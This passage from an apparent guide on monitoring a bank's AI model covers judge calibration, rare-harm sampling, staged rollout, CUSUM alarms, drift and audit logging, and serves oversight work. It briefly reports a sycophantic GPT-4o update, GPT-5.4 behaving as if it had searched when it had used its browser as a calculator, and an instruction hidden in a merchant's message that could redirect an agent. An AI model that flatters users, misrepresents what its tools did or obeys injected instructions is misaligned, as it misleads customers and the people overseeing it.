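### Reporting a judge's results

Many researchers check that a judge agrees well with people and then treat its scores as human ratings. Arawjo simulated this practice and found that it often produces false differences between systems. For ratings on a scale, the risk was highest when agreement was around 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers call "almost perfect". For yes-or-no labels, higher agreement reduced the risk, but in one simulated case with a kappa of 0.81, the test still showed a false difference about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A plausible explanation is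 that a consistent judge adds little noise, so even a small systematic bias looks like a real effect.

Arawjo therefore recommends applying a correction even when agreement looks good, and collecting at least 30 random human labels for each system. That minimum suits average quality scores much better than rare harms. When 0.63% of conversations contain a wrong refusal, a random sample of 30 has about an 83% chance of containing none. Arawjo also insists on using separate conversations to tune the judge and to measure its errors, because even a small prompt change made after looking at disagreements makes the judge seem better than it is.

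The bank's monthly figure should come with the judge's exact model version and prompt, how staff chose conversations for labelling, the agreement between specialists, and the corrected estimate with its interval. Fiedler would add *J*, measured separately for each version of the assistant. If the judge's supplier changes the model, the bank has to measure the error rates again.

### When reviewers find nothing

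Suppose specialists read 3,000 random conversations and find no action without consent. If such actions occur at a rate *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^3000. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05

This gives *p* of about 0.1%. The 3/*n* rule of thumb for the bank's pre-launch tests (the "rule of three" to statisticians) comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. At 200,000 conversations a month, a rate of 0.1% means 200 actions without consent, far more than the bank would tolerate.

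The rule also assumes that reviewers spot every case. If they notice only 80%, the bound rises to 0.125%, or 250 a month. Even if they spot every case, finding one in the sample raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or some 320 a month. A March sample with no cases is weak evidence about April if the supplier updates the model between the two.

The bank can get a much tighter bound by checking only where the harm can happen. It tolerates harm in at most 0.05% of card blocks. Showing that with a clean sample would take 6,000 blocks, but the assistant attempts only about 4,000 a month, so staff can check them all. Reading the exchange just before each block, at half a minute each, would take about 33 hours. Wrong refusals can't be narrowed to a short list like this. Even if specialists read 700 unflagged conversations and found none, the judge could still be missing about 840 cases a month.

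### OpenAI's estimates of mental health emergencies

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, gives figures on a much larger scale. It estimates how many users show signs of three problems in a given week. The groups overlap because one person can show signs of more than one problem.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
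|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% meant more than a million people a week (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*). The 0.07% comes to about 560,000.

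OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the signs of each problem and what good and bad replies look like. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions, and OpenAI then used the guides to track the model's performance before and after release. Because these conversations are rare in ordinary traffic, it also tested its models on hard cases chosen because they were likely to produce bad replies. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, an automated evaluation scored the updated GPT-5 as 92% compliant with the guide, compared with 27% for the previous version.

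In mental health conversations, clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. This improvement looks much smaller than the one in the automated test, but the two comparisons used different older models, so the gap doesn't measure how much the automated scores overstate the new model's performance. The clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of replies, which limits the precision of any score based on their judgement.

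OpenAI published no error rates or intervals for its prevalence estimates, which is their main weakness. A detector with a specificity of 99.93% per user would flag 0.07% of users even if none of them had symptoms. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. It compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But it does not say whether it corrected the published figures for false alarms, or how many real cases its system missed. The true numbers could be well above or below the published figures.

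OpenAI calls the figures initial and warns that they may change materially as its methods and users change. The figures are based on what people wrote, so they cannot show how many had an illness or whether ChatGPT made anyone worse. They give a rough idea of scale but are a weak baseline for later comparison, because a change in the detector could be mistaken for a change in the users.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

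If the assistant refuses a customer a refund in March, the customer may not complain until June, after learning about the refund rules. If the bank counts complaints by the month they arrive, complaints about a bad week in March will be spread over several months. It should count them by the month of the conversation and mark recent months as provisional. If 40% of complaints have usually arrived within 30 days, then 12 complaints after 30 days suggest a total of about 30. That projection will be too high if customers start complaining faster, for instance after a newspaper story.

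No projection can count the customers who never complain. Prediction-powered inference can't fix this either, because Chen and colleagues assume that whether a case gets a human label is unrelated to the truth or the judge's verdict, and that assumption fails when the labelled cases come from complaints.

Follow-up calls to randomly chosen customers are better, though some people will not pick up. Suppose the bank calls 200 customers it refused, 120 answer, and six of those had valid claims. The rate is 5% among those who answered, but for all 200 it could be anywhere from 3%, if nobody else had a valid claim, to 43%, if everyone else did. The true rate is probably much nearer the low end, but the bank would need more answers to confirm that.

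The bank could also send a random 1% of refusals to a fraud specialist before the customer hears the result. With 20,000 refusals a month, that would be 200 cases. The bank would learn within days whether each refusal was right, including for customers who would have given up, and nobody in the sample would lose money because of a mistake by the assistant.

### Measuring without reading everyone's conversations

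Fraud victims tell the bank things they would not want analysts to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic built to study conversations in aggregate. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries and drops groups with too few people or conversations. A model then describes each remaining group, and another check removes any description that still contains private information. Analysts see only the descriptions and the counts. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024, so the bank's monthly traffic would have cost about $100.

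In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the known mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Anthropic also used it to find mistakes in its safety classifiers, which had been flagging job seekers' CVs and Dungeons & Dragons statistics as harmful. This kind of search suits problems the bank doesn't yet know about, because nobody has to name a topic in advance.

Clio is not suited to finding the bank's rarest harms. Tamkin and colleagues say that it cannot pick out a single extreme case, and that it analyses conversations but not their consequences. Two wrong card blocks would go unreported because they fall below the minimum group size. For its own safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts. The bank would need a similar arrangement to contact the customers it had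 misled.

Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026 and opened it to outsiders. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. The results depended on how the researchers worded their questions, and errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. Researchers first tested their questions on a public set of chats, but some questions that worked on those chats produced misleading categories on real traffic. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a question that makes the model name a problem in every conversation will overstate harm. The bank's judge should therefore always be able to answer "no refusal here".

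The appendix also reports that privacy testers at Imperial College London failed to identify any user from the published results. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) dispute in *CLIOPATRA* that this finding is conclusive. In a local copy of Clio, they recovered medical details from up to 65% of the artificial conversations they targeted.

Google has built systems with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy, which add random noise so that the published result would be almost as likely with or without any one person's data. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes one that Google uses in the Recorder app on its Pixel phones. The phone encrypts a transcript, a language model classifies it inside secure hardware that Google's staff cannot look into, and the system releases only totals with noise added. *A differentially private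 framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) applies the same guarantee to a process more like Clio's, with grouping and written summaries.

The noise added by differential privacy matters little for a count of 1,000 wrong refusals but could be larger than a count of two card blocks. Differential privacy also does not correct the judge's mistakes. A noisy total of 3,000 flags would still include about 2,000 false alarms, and the bank could not discover this without human labels. The bank would probably do best to let a few authorised fraud specialists read a small random sample in full and use their labels to correct the judge. Aggregated summaries can cover the rest of the traffic and might reveal problems missing from the bank's list.

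## Releasing in stages, setting baselines and alarm thresholds

Once the bank can measure its indicators, it has to decide how many customers will use the assistant while it learns which values are normal. Software engineers usually release in stages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical order for systems that control networks and similar equipment. Engineers test the new system on stored cases and in simulations, run it silently beside the old one, and then release it to a small share of traffic. They release it fully only after testing the monitoring and the rollback to an earlier version. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) applies similar stages to every change, including new hardware running the same model.

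### Silent running

During silent running, which engineers also call shadow deployment, the new system receives real inputs but nobody uses its outputs. The bank's staff would keep answering customers while the assistant drafted a reply to each message. Staff would not see the drafts, because they might start copying them. Fraud specialists could then judge both replies to each claim, which would give the bank the assistant's rate of wrong refusals and the human baseline. The bank would also log which cards the assistant would have blocked and which ones staff did block.

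Hospitals call this a silent trial, and it can expose faults that tests on stored data miss. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants' swollen kidneys will need surgery. Its score is the chance that it ranks a kidney that needed surgery above one that did not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The model scored 0.90 on images held back from the original data, but 0.50 in silent use on 523 kidneys in late 2020, because it flagged every kidney as needing surgery. The file format caused most of the drop. The training images were JPEGs and many of the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the score to about 0.85. Doctors had not seen the predictions, so no child's treatment depended on them.

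Silent running can also catch faults that depend on live timing. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports an experiment on upgrades to embodied agents, AI systems that control a robot or other body. Of the faults detected before activation, the researchers found 60% through tests in an isolated environment and the other 40% through silent running. Instability in how the agents retried failed actions appeared only in silent running.

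This stage has no agreed length. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run at a children's hospital, where researchers stored predictions for 1,052 admissions and checked them month by month. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found that silent evaluation still has no standard method. With 200,000 conversations a month, the bank could get fairly precise figures within weeks, but the silent run should probably last at least one full month to include paydays and rent days.

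The main weakness of silent running is that the bank can test only one reply at a time, because the customer's next message answers the staff member rather than the assistant's draft. The bank can't see whether a customer would have given up after the assistant's refusal or misunderstood its request to confirm a card block.

### Replaying old conversations before an update

After launch, the bank can test an update on conversations it already has. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of this method at OpenAI, covering about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The researchers cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, had the new model write the next reply, and used automated judges to count 20 kinds of bad behaviour. After release, they ran the same count on live traffic.

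OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that when the live rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations had predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the types of banned content that OpenAI's difficult test prompts also covered, the replay was right 92% of the time and the prompts 54%. The replay's median estimate was off by a factor of 1.5. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both replayed and real conversations as tests, compared with nearly all conventional tests.

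The method made one very large error. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, and it did so 21 times as often as the replay predicted. The replay was also no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many rates hardly changed. OpenAI adds that it cannot measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. In its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI used replay estimates mainly to check that nothing had become much worse, and they don't seem reliable enough for much more than that. The bank would also need a simulated card system, or a replay could block a real customer's card.

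### Release to a few customers, then more

In the next stage, which engineers call a canary release, the bank gives the assistant to a small share of customers. Starting with 1% would mean about 2,000 conversations a month, including about 200 refusals and 40 attempted card blocks. Specialists can read all the refusals. If 2% of them were wrong, which is the bank's threshold, the specialists would expect to find four. If 6% were wrong, they would expect about 12, which would stand out.

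Card blocks are harder to assess. Even if all 40 had consent, the true rate of blocks without consent could be as high as about 7%, and the bank tolerates only 0.05%. A longer trial at 1% would not produce enough card blocks to measure so low a rate within a reasonable time, so the bank has to test the confirmation step directly. Engineers can use test accounts to make the assistant attempt 1,000 blocks without consent, and count how many the step stops.

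The bank should choose the customers at random and compare them with customers whom staff serve over the same weeks. A comparison with last month would mix the assistant's effect with the effects of anything else that had changed, such as a new scam. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that research on staged release has mostly covered ordinary software, with little on releasing a model while its inputs are drifting. A model retrained in response to drift may also have learned from data that the drift corrupted.

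The table gives one possible plan. The last column lists what the bank must show is working, using planted faults where it can, before it moves to the next stage.

| Stage | What the bank measures | What must work before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running on all conversations | Wrong refusals by the assistant and by staff on the same claims; card blocks the assistant would have made | Logs capture every planted test conversation; staff have measured the automated judge's error rates; the risk committee has approved the baselines |
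| 1% of customers | Every refusal and card block; how often customers give up or ask for a person | The confirmation step stops planted blocks; a test alarm reaches the person who must act; staff can take over within an hour |
| 10%, then 50% | A weighted sample of refusals; every card block; near misses against the baseline | Sampling gives about the same rates as full reading did; engineers have recalculated alarm limits for the new volume; rollback works at that volume |
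| Nearly all customers | The same indicators, with 1% of customers still going to staff for comparison | Each update goes through the stages again |

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends rolling back the whole configuration, including the data and code that a model depends on. If the bank restored last month's model but kept this month's index of refund rules, it would be running a combination that nobody had tested. At first launch, there is no earlier version of the assistant, so rolling back means returning the work to the bank's own staff. If the bank moves them to other jobs as soon as the assistant reaches 50%, it won't be able to roll back.

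The bank can also expand the assistant's powers separately from the share of customers it serves, for example by having it only answer questions at first and letting it block cards later. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI system should get more freedom to act only when each safety requirement has a measurable signal, an action fixed in advance and a named owner. The paper is conceptual, so it offers no evidence about how well this condition works, but the bank can easily check whether the condition is met before each expansion.

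### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 had passed through several stages of testing, which OpenAI describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Engineers ran the model on stored test sets, and experienced staff talked to it in what the company calls "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch but mostly covered harm by malicious users. Finally, in an A/B test, a small number of users tried the model while OpenAI tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it.

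The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had rated highly. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery).

The stored tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems. OpenAI chose to launch on the basis of the good results despite the testers' concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

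The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began the full rollback, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and attributed the problem to relying too much on short-term feedback.

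OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but journalists later described the testers' warning as more specific. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, cites three employees who said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the company had identified the problem before launch but was not measuring it.

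OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B figures look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, try some models with volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. By August 2025 it was measuring sycophancy in stored tests and in live use. In early A/B tests of GPT-5's main model, the rate of sycophancy was 69% lower than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% lower for paying users, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

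A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people, but it might not have revealed the fault sooner, because the fault raised the ratings that OpenAI was watching. Satisfaction scores could mislead the bank in the same way. One precaution is to give testers' doubts a formal role. For example, if two fraud specialists object to an answer style, the bank could pause expansion until someone has labelled 200 conversations for that problem.

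### A baseline for near misses

The bank still needs a leading indicator for its third hazard, blocking the wrong card. Suppose it adds a software check that compares the card the assistant is about to block with the one the customer described, and stops the block if they differ. During silent running, the check would have stopped an average of three blocks a day. The risk committee accepts this as the baseline and wants to know if the rate doubles to six.

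Thirty days at three a day gives only 90 near misses, so the true daily average could be between about 2.4 and 3.7. The average may also change even if the assistant doesn't. Williams and colleagues found that rates of bad behaviour often varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, though OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during those periods. The bank should therefore recalculate the baseline after the assistant has been live for a month or two, provided specialists find nothing wrong in that period.

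### A fixed limit and a CUSUM chart

The simplest alarm goes off when one day's count reaches a fixed limit. If near misses occur independently at an average of three a day and the limit is ten, the chance of a false alarm on any given day is about 0.0011. The average time between false alarms is one divided by this probability, as SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* explains, or about 900 days. If the rate doubles to six a day, the daily chance of an alarm rises to 0.084, and the alarm takes about 12 days on average to go off.

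This alarm is slow because it uses only one day's count at a time. A week of sevens and eights would never set it off, although such a week would be extraordinary at three a day. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, carries evidence over from one day to the next:

total today = max(0, total yesterday + today's count − *k*)

The alarm goes off when the total exceeds a limit, *h*. The reference value, *k*, lies between the normal rate and the worrying one, so the total tends to fall in normal times and rise after a shift. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the chart resets negative totals to zero because they only mean that recent data look normal. Without the reset, a long quiet period would push the total far below zero and delay the next alarm.

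For measurements that follow a bell curve, the best *k* is halfway between the two rates. For counts like these, it is slightly lower, at (6 − 3) / ln(6/3) = 4.33. The table covers nine days, with *h* set to 10 and the rate doubling on day 4.

| Day | Near misses | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 4.33 = −1.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 + 5 − 4.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 + 2 − 4.33 = −1.66 | 0 |
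| 4 | 7 | 0 + 7 − 4.33 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.67 + 5 − 4.33 | 3.34 |
| 6 | 8 | 3.34 + 8 − 4.33 | 7.01 |
| 7 | 4 | 7.01 + 4 − 4.33 | 6.68 |
| 8 | 6 | 6.68 + 6 − 4.33 | 8.35 |
| 9 | 7 | 8.35 + 7 − 4.33 | 11.02 (alarm) |

The CUSUM raises an alarm on the sixth day after the change, while the fixed limit of ten never triggers one. This chart takes an average of six to seven days to detect a doubling, and its false alarms are on average at least 1,000 days apart. The 1,000-day minimum follows from the choice of *k*. Each point added to the total doubles the strength of the evidence that the rate has doubled, so a total of 10 means that the counts since the last reset are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable at six a day as at three. A standard result in statistics converts this ratio into a minimum average time between false alarms.

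A CUSUM can be slower to raise an alarm than a fixed limit when a fault is sudden and brief. A single day with 12 near misses after a quiet spell would exceed the fixed limit but raise the CUSUM only to 7.67. The bank could run both, with the fixed limit set high.

These figures assume that near misses occur independently, but real ones may cluster, for instance when one confusing message goes out to thousands of customers. If the daily count still averages three but its variance is six instead of three, a limit of ten could give a false alarm about every 52 days instead of every 900. The bank can use the baseline period to check for clustering before it relies on the alarm.

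The figures also assume a steady volume of about 133 attempted blocks a day, since more attempts bring more near misses. When only 10% of customers have the assistant, the baseline is 0.3 near misses a day, and a CUSUM with *k* scaled to match would take nearly two months to detect a doubling in that rate. Alarms therefore give little protection in the early stages, so staff have to read cases in full.

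### Watching many indicators

Even if each indicator gives a false alarm only once in 900 days, 20 independent indicators will together give one about every 45 days. If the bank also tracks each indicator for five groups of customers, it will have 100 charts and a false alarm every nine days. Staff who keep finding nothing will probably start to look less carefully.

The bank can raise the limits, but alarms will then come somewhat more slowly. The table compares the original limits with higher ones that suit about 20 indicators.

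| Alarm | Average days between false alarms, per indicator | Average days to catch a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more in a day | 900 | 12 |
| 12 or more in a day | 14,000 | 50 |
| CUSUM with *h* at 10 | At least 1,000 | 6 to 7 |
| CUSUM with *h* at 14.3 | At least 20,000 | 9 to 10 |

The stricter fixed limit takes four times as long to catch a doubling, while the stricter CUSUM takes only about three days longer. SAS, which makes statistical software, describes designing a CUSUM by choosing *h* and *k* so that the average wait for an alarm is long when nothing has changed and short when something has. The bank can also give its alarms different consequences. Most could prompt someone to read 50 conversations, and only a few would need to switch off a function.

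### Error budgets

A CUSUM detects change, so it will not flag an assistant whose error rate has been high but steady since launch. If 6% of refusals were wrong during the baseline period and 6% are wrong now, the chart will not raise an alarm. An error budget addresses this by limiting how much failure the organisation will accept over a period.

Error budgets come from Google's reliability engineers. If a service should be available 99.9% of the time, its error budget is the remaining 0.1%, or about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. The team can release new features while some of the budget remains. Once it is used up, the team stops releasing features and works on reliability. Developers and reliability engineers have less to argue about because they agreed on the rule in advance.

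The bank's 2% threshold, applied to 20,000 refusals a month, gives a budget of 400 wrong refusals. At the 1,250 a month estimated in the earlier sampling example, the assistant would use up that budget in under ten days. The bank would then stop expanding, and staff would take over all refusals, as its risk committee had already decided.

Unlike a few minutes of downtime, however, which inconvenience many people slightly, a wrong refusal may cost one person their savings. The bank can reasonably use an error budget to control how fast it expands the assistant, but each customer it finds within the 400 still needs their money back. Some events, such as blocking a card on a fraudster's instructions, should probably have a budget of zero.

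### When the inputs change

Correct labels take time and money to get, so many organisations also watch the inputs, which they can measure at once. A common tool, which banks have long used for credit scores, is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst sorts cases into groups and compares each group's share now with its share in the baseline:

PSI = sum over groups of (share now − baseline share) × ln(share now / baseline share)

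By a widely used rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change, and more than 0.25 a major one. Suppose that at baseline 50% of the bank's conversations are general payment questions, 30% are card problems, 15% are ordinary refund claims and 5% come from customers whom a fraudster tricked into paying. A new scam then raises the last group's share to 10%, and general questions fall to 45%. The PSI is 0.005 + 0.035 = 0.04. By the rule of thumb, this is little change, although the share of conversations from the people most at risk from a wrong refusal has doubled. The bank would do better to track that share on a separate chart.

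The cut-offs are also the same for every sample size. With ten groups and only 100 conversations in each sample, random variation alone gives an average PSI of about 0.18, which would look like a moderate change. With 200,000 conversations in each sample, the average is almost zero.

A more basic problem is that inputs can drift without affecting accuracy. Kwong and colleagues tested several explanations for the kidney model's failure. The patients in the silent trial were younger than those in the training data, averaging 35 weeks instead of 61, and the share of obstructed kidneys on the right side had changed too. Either shift could have set off an input alarm. But when they gave the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney, its score rose only from 0.50 to 0.51. Correcting the file format raised it to about 0.85, although the patients were just as young as before. In a second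 silent trial, after retraining, the model scored 0.92 from the images alone and 0.91 with the patient details added.

Williams and colleagues found something similar in a different setting. When they separated the sources of error in their GPT-5.4 forecasts, the largest errors came mainly from technical differences between the replay and the live system, and less from changes in what users were asking. With a perfect replay environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Two cases don't establish a rule, but they suggest checking file formats, software versions and tool connections before blaming a change in customers.

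Accuracy can also fall while the inputs stay the same. If the refund rules change, for example, refusals that used to be correct become wrong while the PSI stays at zero. The engineers will discover the problem only from fresh human labels or from someone who tells them about the new rule. Rao and colleagues list drift detection among the challenges that practitioners have yet to solve. An input alarm is a good reason for the bank to label more conversations from the group that has grown, but the absence of an alarm doesn't justify labeling fewer.

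The cause of the drift also affects the remedy. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* treats retraining the model, alerting a person and restoring an earlier version as separate responses, and tests the size of the rollback margin by experiment instead of relying on habit. If a faulty update caused the wrong refusals, rollback should fix them. If a new refund rule caused them, last month's assistant would apply the old rule and make the same mistakes, so staff would have to take over refusals until the engineers had updated it. (Makers of medical devices can get some updates approved in advance.)

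## Recording events and keeping an audit trail

An alarm can show the bank that wrong refusals have risen. Engineers then have to choose between restoring last month's assistant and handing refusals to staff. To decide, they need to know which model and which refund rules produced each wrong refusal, and they can find out only if the software recorded both at the time.

### What a log entry needs

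A good log entry lets someone who was not there, such as an auditor a year later, work out what happened without asking the engineers. Under the draft international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, an entry usually contains the time, the component that wrote it, a code for the type of event, the data and a severity level (iTeh Standards, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*). For an AI assistant, the data have to identify the model, its instructions and the documents it looked up, because a change to any of these can change the answer.

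Suppose a thief takes a customer's travel credit card. The customer asks the assistant to block it, and the assistant tries to block the customer's everyday debit card instead. The software check that compares the two cards stops the block, so this is a near miss. A full entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | What the bank recorded | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
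| Identifiers | Conversation C-58213, action 3, customer reference 7Q41 | Which other entries belong to the same conversation |
| Time | 12 March 2027, UTC: request at 14:02:11, attempted block at 14:02:39 | The order of events |
| Versions | Model 4.1, prompt 23, configuration 88, all live since 11 March under approval A-107 | Whether such near misses began with a release |
| Input | "Someone's stolen my travel card, block it please", later "yes" | What the customer wanted |
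| Retrieved material | Card list: everyday debit card ending 4471, travel credit card ending 9026 | Whether the assistant had the right information |
| Output | "Shall I block your card now?" | What the customer agreed to |
| Tool call | Request to block the card ending 4471 | What the assistant tried to do |
| Permissions | Could block any card of this customer, who had logged in with a fingerprint | Whether the assistant stayed within its authority |
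| Safeguard results | Confirmation step, version 5: passed. Card check, version 2: stopped, because the customer had described the card ending 9026 | Which safeguard worked |
| Human action | Staff member S-310 took over at 14:03:20 and blocked the card ending 9026 at 14:04:05 | How long the thief had a working card |

The assistant had the correct card list, so a faulty lookup did not cause the mistake. Its question didn't name the card, but the customer's "yes" still satisfied the confirmation step, so the bank's indicator for actions without consent would have missed the problem. That version of the prompt had gone live the day before, so engineers would want to check whether the previous version told the assistant to name the card when asking.

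The blocked request never reached the card system, so this near miss is recorded only if the assistant's own log includes stopped actions. When a fraud specialist reviews the case a week later, their verdict should go into a new entry that links to the original, because editing the original would erase the record of what the bank knew on 12 March.

Records of failures need similar detail. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, describes the ISO draft's requirements for recording errors, which cover the failed operation, any retries, the fallback, what the user was told, and the steps to recover. For the bank, these records would distinguish a customer whose card block failed and then succeeded from one who left wrongly thinking the card was safe.

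### Why rerunning the model does not replace a log

An engineer without a full log might rerun the customer's message to see how the assistant responds. But a language model usually picks each word, or part of a word, at random from the likely ones, so two runs can diverge after a few words. If the assistant wrongly refuses a particular claim one time in 20, there is a 36% chance that 20 reruns would produce no wrong refusal, and the engineer might conclude that the customer had misremembered.

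A model set always to choose the most likely word can still give different answers to the same request. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0. Servers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order of the sums. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the same request 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. They also showed how to remove the variation, but a bank that rents a model can't assume its supplier has done so.

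The customer will also have a new card, the refund rules will be different, and the supplier may have withdrawn the old model. Asking the assistant why it chose the debit card doesn't help much either, because it generates a new answer that may have little to do with what caused the error.

Reruns become useful once a log exists. Engineers could load the recorded card list into a simulated card system and run the exchange 200 times with the new prompt, 23, and 200 times with the old one, 22. If the wrong card comes up 30 times with the new prompt and never with the old one, the prompt change is probably the cause.

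### Following an agent across several systems

A card block involves one other system, but a dispute may involve five. The assistant reads the payment record, looks up the refund rules, gets a fraud score, opens a case and passes it to a second agent that writes to the merchant's bank. Each system keeps its own log with its own clock. Nearly five conversations start every minute on average, so if one clock is off by two minutes, an investigator who matches entries by time will find about nine possible matches.

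Software engineers record a request from start to finish as a trace, which consists of spans. Each span records a single operation, when it started and ended, and which span caused it. Each system that handles the request passes the trace's identifier to the next, so an investigator can later collect all the entries with that identifier.

The identifier does not show who authorized each system's actions. If the assistant uses one shared account, the dispute system will log that account's name for every case, whether the customer asked for the dispute or the second agent opened it by mistake. The bank therefore has to pass on the customer's reference, the name of the agent that made the request and the permission it used. It should also record what each agent read, because an instruction hidden in a merchant's message could have redirected the second agent.

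OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides common names and formats for traces and other measurements. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* covers events, metrics, model calls and agent operations. In its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, each span represents one model call, and the span's name combines the operation with the requested model. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends these conventions to agents.

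These conventions are still unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, where they had "Development" status and no official release as of 21 August. Greptime (2026), a database company, found no public timetable for a stable version in May. It also lists what recent versions changed:

- Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's supplier.
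- Version 1.38 added details of tool calls and a standard event for evaluations.
- Version 1.39 covered the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools.
- Version 1.40 added a span for retrieving documents.

Retrieved documents and tool calls matter a great deal in the bank's near miss, and a bank that adopted the conventions early would have had to invent some of its own fields to record them. Existing tools also keep using the old field names until someone switches them. If the assistant uses the new name for the supplier and the second agent uses the old one, a search for either name will miss the entries that use the other. The bank can record the version of the conventions in each entry and keep a table that translates between versions.

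A stable convention would not give the bank an audit trail by itself. Tools that follow the conventions generally leave out the text of prompts and answers by default because it may be sensitive. Many teams also keep only a sample of traces to save money. Sampling works well for finding slow servers, but with 80 stopped card blocks a month, a 1% sample would keep about one. It seems safer for the bank to write every attempted action, with its trace identifier, to a separate, complete log.

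### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and AI for listed uses such as assessing creditworthiness. The bank's assistant probably isn't high-risk, because it answers questions and blocks cards but doesn't decide who gets a loan. The Act is still a useful guide to what a legislator considers a minimum, and the bank would need to meet its requirements if it later let the assistant assess loan applications.

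Article 12 of the amended AI Act requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to the provider's post-market monitoring, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

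Article 12 prescribes the contents of logs only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider has to decide which events are relevant.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers. Other law, especially data protection law, can change the period. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records they already hold under financial services law.

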